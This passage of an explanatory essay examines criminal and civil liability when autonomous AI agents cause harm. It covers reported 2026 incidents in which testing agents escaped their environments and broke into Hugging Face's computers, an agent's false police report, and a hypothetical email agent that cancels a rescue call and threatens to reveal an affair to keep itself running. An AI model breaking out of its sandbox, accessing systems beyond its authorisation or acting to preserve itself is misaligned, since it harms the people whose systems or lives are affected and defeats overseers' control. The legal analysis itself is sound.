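Reruns could also help show whether Claude's belief that it was in a simulation affected what it did. If Claude stopped attacking once the signs that the target was real became unmistakable, that belief was probably affecting its actions.

In a prosecution today, though, the people's mistake is the one that matters. Anthropic's staff and the partner that built the tests thought the environment had no internet connection. If they honestly believed this, they did not intentionally or knowingly cause access to anyone else's computer. They may have been negligent in not checking, but none of the offences in the table makes negligent access a crime.

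The British testers could not say the same, because they had connected the model to the internet themselves. They could say only that they had not expected it to leave its assigned target. This claim is weaker because they knew that the model was good at hacking and that its safeguards were off. Even if the claim is strong enough in August 2026, it might be too weak a year later because the results are now public.

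The rule would work differently against someone who lied to an agent. If a thief got Claude to break into a bank's network by telling it the network was a simulation, Claude's mistake would make it an innocent instrument, and the thief would be guilty of the break-in.

### The English Computer Misuse Act

The result is much the same under English law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so a developer who released an agent onto the internet could not avoid liability by saying that the agent chose its own targets. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

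Section 3 carries up to ten years in prison and covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. Under the Act, doing an act includes causing one, which makes the offence easier to apply to someone working through software. But recklessness is again enough only for the effect on the computer, and the person must *know* that the act is unauthorised. In 2015 Parliament added a more serious offence, which also requires this knowledge, for acts that cause or risk serious damage to things like human welfare or national security.

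Both countries' laws therefore punish people who break in and are careless about what happens next, but not people who are careless about whether their software breaks in. This gap made sense when a program went only where somebody sent it. A prosecutor could try to fill it by arguing that a tester who restarts an experiment after several escapes knows that another is coming, since knowing that a result is practically certain is close to intending it. Each incident that a company records strengthens this argument.

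### Lawsuits instead of charges

American prosecutors have a political reason to try, because Executive Order 14409, issued by the White House in June 2026, makes AI-enabled hacking a priority. It calls for enforcing § 1030 against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", and also mentions people who use AI agents to take data for criminal purposes. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The risk of attracting a prosecutor's interest is new, but Alston & Bird point out that the order does not expand the Act. Its wording also suggests someone who uses AI *in order to* break in, which neither developer was doing.

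According to Alston & Bird, by the end of July 2026 no case had dealt with criminal liability under the Act for hacking by autonomous agents. The legal actions that followed over the next few months were civil suits and investigations.

LASST sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit comes closest to a criminal case because LASST argues that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code by knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's computers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". A judge could decide whether OpenAI had violated a criminal statute, but only on the balance of probabilities, and a finding against the company would not be a conviction.

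LASST does not own the computers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other laws. It must show its own injury, and it says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This may be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a medical association in 2023. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents, and does not ask for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

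The word "knowingly" may limit how much LASST would gain from the order it wants. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, a similar escape next year might not violate the order either.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI had a culture that put growth ahead of safety, deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, and misled the public about how closely it watched them. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

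These claims do not require Bonta to prove that anyone intended a break-in. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them may not matter for a nuisance claim, but it would be important in a criminal case, because only people who noticed the signs and ignored them could be reckless. Public nuisance can also be a misdemeanour in California, but Bonta has asked only for civil remedies.

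He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. The order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalty.

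OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That other labs have the same problem does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and it makes the problem harder to call unforeseeable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes Pusateri as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. Bonta disputes that OpenAI was transparent, saying that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

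Other plaintiffs have asked for more. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and in September asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that several states have jointly demanded information about the breach. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including a false report that an AI agent made to the Philadelphia police. As of 13 November no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded, according to Bot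 Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### Blaming the agent

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers developers, deployers and probably users.

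The section leaves most other arguments open. A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. Anthropic and the partner that built the faulty tests could therefore blame each other. LASST may have particular trouble showing "harm to the plaintiff", because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers and LASST's loss is the time its staff spent responding.

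More importantly, barring a defence does not prove the plaintiff's case. Section 502 requires OpenAI to have acted *knowingly*, so if OpenAI says it did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, it is denying something the plaintiff must prove. LASST could reply that this is the barred defence in different words. OpenAI has the stronger argument, because section 1714.46 is about who caused the harm, not what the company knew. But if a court agrees with OpenAI, section 1714.46 will help plaintiffs mostly in cases where they only have to prove carelessness.

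The section has no effect on criminal trials, and Alston & Bird note the same of the federal law. A legislature could not simply extend it to criminal trials, because the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A state that keeps "knowingly" in its hacking law therefore cannot stop a company from arguing that it did not know. To convict a developer that carelessly lets its agents break into other people's computers, the state would have to rewrite the offence.

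## What if no one is criminally liable?

Even if legislatures rewrote the hacking laws, AI systems would still cause some harms for which no court could convict anyone. Nerantzi and Sartor use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where the state cannot legitimately punish anyone, human or machine, for such a harm. Such gaps are easy to confuse with other cases that end without a conviction.

Suppose the email agent also handles emergency alerts, and it cancels the rescue call for the trapped executive, who dies. His family might see nobody convicted for any of these reasons:

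- Nobody was at fault. The developer tested the model carefully, the company followed its advice, and no one could have expected the agent to cancel the call.
- Somebody was at fault, but prosecutors cannot prove it. The IT director read a warning about this exact danger and ignored it, but no record of the warning survives.
- Many people were slightly at fault. An engineer skipped a test, a manager brought the launch forward and the IT director skimmed the instructions, but no single lapse was bad enough for manslaughter.

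Strictly speaking, a responsibility gap exists only if nobody was at fault. If the record of the warning has disappeared, a guilty person escapes liability, as also happens with crimes that don't involve AI. Cases where fault is spread across several people are harder to classify, because each of them did something wrong but none deserves the blame for a death.

A company can reduce that last problem by deciding in advance who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must assign under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a named manager had owned the risk of cancelled rescue calls, a prosecutor could at least ask what that manager did about it.

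### The wish to find a culprit

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the link between control and blame. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual is in control and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold may do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict.

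One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The lift is not faulty in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that it cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some of what they do.

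Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the victim's need for money from the wish to see someone punished. He thinks the law can compensate victims fairly easily, through strict liability or social insurance, but that the wish for punishment is harder to satisfy. He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and based punishments more on blame than on deterrence. If a robot cannot deserve punishment, and the people behind it were neither reckless nor grossly negligent, there is no proper target for punishment. Danaher fears that people will then punish someone who does not deserve it, or lose trust in the courts and take the law into their own hands.

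The fear about the courts rests on a disputed theory that people's ideas about punishment are largely fixed. Danaher notes that its critics think these ideas depend on culture and can change. He also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution. If the public has nobody to blame for a death, these opponents might persuade people to care more about preventing the next one.

### How often is nobody at fault?

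True gaps may be rare. The lift's manufacturer could have programmed a maximum waiting time, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible if it sold the lifts without proper warnings. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile case of a hard AI crime, meaning one for which no human is culpable. The 2026 break-ins are not clear examples either, because somebody at OpenAI or Anthropic may well have been careless. A legislature that wants to punish such carelessness can change the offence.

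The law also tolerates accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio with a 20-minute delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance after many other accidents. The executive's death feels different because the agent seems to have chosen it. But someone who believes in punishing people because they deserve it has no reason to object, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it.

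Insisting on a conviction anyway can produce scapegoats, such as a clerk who had 48 seconds to review each message. Danaher adds that companies could exploit how people assign blame. In studies he cites, people held robots more responsible when the robots acted more independently or looked more human, and less when the robots explained their actions. A developer could therefore deflect blame by giving its agent a human face and hiding how it works.

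### What would make a developer pay for a safeguard?

If nobody deserves punishment, the law still has to decide who bears the loss and how to prevent the next one.

| Remedy | Who pays | What someone must prove | Developer's incentive | Deployer's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness that caused the death | To take reasonable care, if families can prove its absence | The same |
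| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the death | To make the product safer, even beyond reasonable care | Weak, unless it sells or substantially changes the agent |
| Insurance or a no-fault fund | Everyone who pays premiums or a levy | For a fund, only that an AI agent caused the death | Depends on whether safer products pay less | Depends on whether careful users pay less |
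| A new offence | The offender, but a fine goes to the state | The offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Depends on the penalty and the odds of conviction | The same, if the offence covers deployers |

In an invented example, a developer sells the agent to 100,000 companies. At each one, there is a 1 in 25,000 chance per year that somebody dies because the agent cancels a rescue call, so the developer can expect four deaths a year. The damages are €1 million for each death. For €1.2 million a year, the developer could make the agent wait for a person to confirm before it cancels any call. This would prevent three of the four deaths. The fourth would still happen because somebody would occasionally confirm without checking.

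The next table shows the developer's yearly costs when each rule applies alone, assuming that a developer with the safeguard is neither negligent nor guilty of the new offence.

| Rule | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Cheaper to install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence; every family wins | €4.0m | €1.2m | Yes |
| Negligence; one family in five wins | €0.8m | €1.2m | **No** |
| Strict liability; every family wins | €4.0m | €1.2m + €1.0m = €2.2m | Yes |
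| Strict liability; half the families win | €2.0m | €1.2m + €0.5m = €1.7m | Yes |
| Fund; flat levy of €40 per customer | €4.0m | €1.2m + €4.0m = €5.2m | **No** |
| Insurance priced by risk | €4.0m | €1.2m + €1.0m = €2.2m | Yes |
| New offence; €10m fine, 10% chance of conviction | €1.0m | €1.2m | **No** |

Negligence works well if families can prove their case, but most of the evidence is in the developer's files. A family must show which precautions the developer left out and that a reasonable developer would have taken them. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy does not remove this burden. And once the developer has installed the safeguard, the family of the one person who still dies each year gets nothing.

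The deployer in this example also has to do little to avoid being negligent. Paying someone to watch the alerts at night might cost €50,000 a year, while the expected loss at any one company is €1 million ÷ 25,000 = €40. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company is not negligent if it has no night watch, but it would be if it ignored a free setting that kept the agent away from emergency calls.

### Product liability in Europe

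Under strict product liability, the family does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software that reaches the market, or first goes into use, after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December, but some are late. Only three had finished by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers update AI agents often, so this could soon affect many of them.

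A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that cancels a rescue call to keep itself running would surely fail this test. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. This rule would count against an agent sold as an alarm system.

The directive also covers cases like Matthias's lift, because courts must take into account a product's ability to go on learning after the sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software they still control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. So a developer that can still update its agent cannot escape liability by saying that the agent changed.

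The family must still prove the defect and its link to the death, but the directive makes this easier. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to DataGuidance, claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. A criminal court could not make up for missing evidence in this way, because it cannot convict a developer on a presumption that the developer failed to rebut.

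Several companies may have to pay. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company trained the model, and the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Neither can reduce what it owes the family by pointing to the deployer's mistake. The deployer would usually not be liable under the directive itself, but it could become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent and put it into service.

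Only human beings can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not. A threat to reveal an affair would be covered only if it caused a medically recognised psychological injury. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes them.

Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while they controlled the product. After the published tests of 2025, a developer would struggle to prove this about cancelled rescue calls. But the defence might succeed if the agent did something unforeseeable. That is also when the victim is most likely to face a responsibility gap. Member states may remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

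The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act is enough. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, takes the same view. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and a fine for breaking them does not compensate a victim.

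### Strict liability in the United States

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American law already has an answer. People who engage in exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm even if they took every precaution. Porcaro would apply this rule to advanced AI because nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure.

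Abbott and Sarch doubted in 2019 that using AI was unusually dangerous, and pointed out that it could make some activities, such as driving, safer. Both views can be right about different uses. Testing a hacking agent with its safeguards off is quite like blasting, but having an agent sort email is not.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competition with their own customers. A volunteer who publishes a model cannot insure against everything strangers do with it. The European directive avoids this problem by exempting free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes also has a reason to stop selling to them and offer the same services itself.

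### Insurance and no-fault funds

Strict liability is of little use if the liable company is bankrupt. A legislature could make developers or deployers buy insurance before they use certain agents, as drivers must in many countries. Insurers would then have a reason to demand safeguards. But premiums would be hard to set, because a flaw in one model affects every copy and could lead to thousands of claims at once.

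Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. A fund could pay the executive's family even if the death was nobody's fault. Abbott and Sarch suggest that owners, developers or users of AI could pay a tax into such a fund, and they give three precedents:

- The American vaccine injury programme compensates people whom a covered vaccine has harmed, using a tax on each vaccine.
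- The Price-Anderson Act created a pool of money for victims of nuclear accidents, regardless of who was at fault.
- New Zealand has replaced most lawsuits over accidental injuries with public insurance.

The European directive lets member states use compensation schemes when a victim cannot otherwise be paid because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money.

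A flat levy gives the developer no reason to buy the safeguard, because it pays €40 per customer either way. The fund could correct this by charging less for agents with a good safety record, or by recovering money from careless companies after it has paid the family. Either change would bring back some of the disputes about cause and fault that the fund was meant to avoid, but the family would not have to wait for them to be resolved.

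### New offences

Criminal law is less useful when nobody was at fault. A new offence that requires fault would not apply, and one that does not require it would mean convicting a blameless person. New offences are better suited to carelessness that current law does not punish or that prosecutors cannot prove.

In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. This would address the gap in the Computer Misuse Act. But any capable coding model might fit that description, so a conviction would depend almost entirely on what counted as negligent.

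Abbott and Sarch imagine an "AI Abuse Act" that could also punish failures to design, test and monitor AI systems responsibly. They would not punish developers merely because their systems could foreseeably do some kind of serious harm, since most early developers of the internet would have been guilty of that. They also suggest an offence for criminals whose AI does more damage than they planned. If hackers used an AI system to steal money and it shut down a power grid, they would be guilty of causing that harm too, even though they could not have foreseen it. This offence would not help the executive's family, because nobody in the example set out to commit a crime.

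In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters of such liability want to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The bill may be hard to pass because Hawley is at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

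Senator Bernie Sanders would act before any harm occurs. His September 2026 bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Developers could face up to 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill targets much more powerful systems than an email agent.

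For the email agent, a narrow offence of selling an agent that can cancel emergency calls without a person's confirmation would probably work best. With a 10% chance of conviction, the fine would have to exceed €12 million to make the safeguard the cheaper choice. If the narrow wording raised that chance to 50%, the threshold would fall to €2.4 million.

### Should executives face prison?

A large company may treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) argues that AI companies and the people who run them should face heavy financial risks and possibly jail for irresponsible conduct. Baker does not trust the current federal government to regulate AI or prosecute its makers fairly, and looks to the states to prosecute under existing law. Common Dreams' *If AI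 Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) raises the harsher possibility of prosecuting executives whenever a system they created breaks the law.

Danaher considers a version of this idea based on command responsibility, under which military commanders answer for their troops' crimes. Senior managers would know before releasing a robot that they would answer for what it did, which should make them more careful and would make it fairer to blame them.

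Another reason Abbott and Sarch give for choosing someone senior is that a company required to name a person responsible for its AI system might pick a junior employee to take the blame. They would require the company to name an executive, just as American securities law requires an executive to vouch for certain financial filings.

In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. Danaher uses the case to show a difficulty with holding executives liable in the same way. A rule that strict may punish executives who did nothing wrong. But if the rule requires them to have known about the danger, there may again be nobody to convict, and executives have a reason not to ask about it.

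Danaher also worries that harsh rules could delay useful machines, such as self-driving cars that would save lives, and that some AI systems come from loose networks of contributors with no senior managers. The worry about delay applies most strongly to a rule that punishes executives regardless of what they did, because their only sure way to avoid prison would be to release nothing.

A narrower rule could avoid both punishing blameless executives and letting ignorant ones escape liability. The law could require a named executive to read safety test results and sign a decision on each serious danger the tests revealed. An executive who refused to read them, or who signed a statement they knew was false, would be guilty of that misconduct whether or not anyone died, but one who read the results and made a reasonable decision would not be guilty even if the agent later let someone die.
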